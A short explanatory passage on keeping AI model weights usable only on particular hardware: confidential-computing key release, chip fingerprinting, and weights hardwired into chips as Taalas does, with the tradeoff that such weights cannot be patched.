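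An owner can also try to make copies of a model useless except on particular hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three approaches. The first is the encryption and key release that confidential computing already provides. The second uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint for each chip and ties the model's calculations to that fingerprint, so the weights give correct results only on the intended chip. The third builds the weights permanently into a chip's transistors, as the company Taalas does. Its chips generate about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU.

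A Taalas chip has model weights built into its circuit, so there is no ordinary model file for a thief to copy, though someone with a laboratory might still try to read the weights from the chip's physical structure. The owner can't change those weights either, so correcting a serious fault in them would mean manufacturing and delivering new chips.
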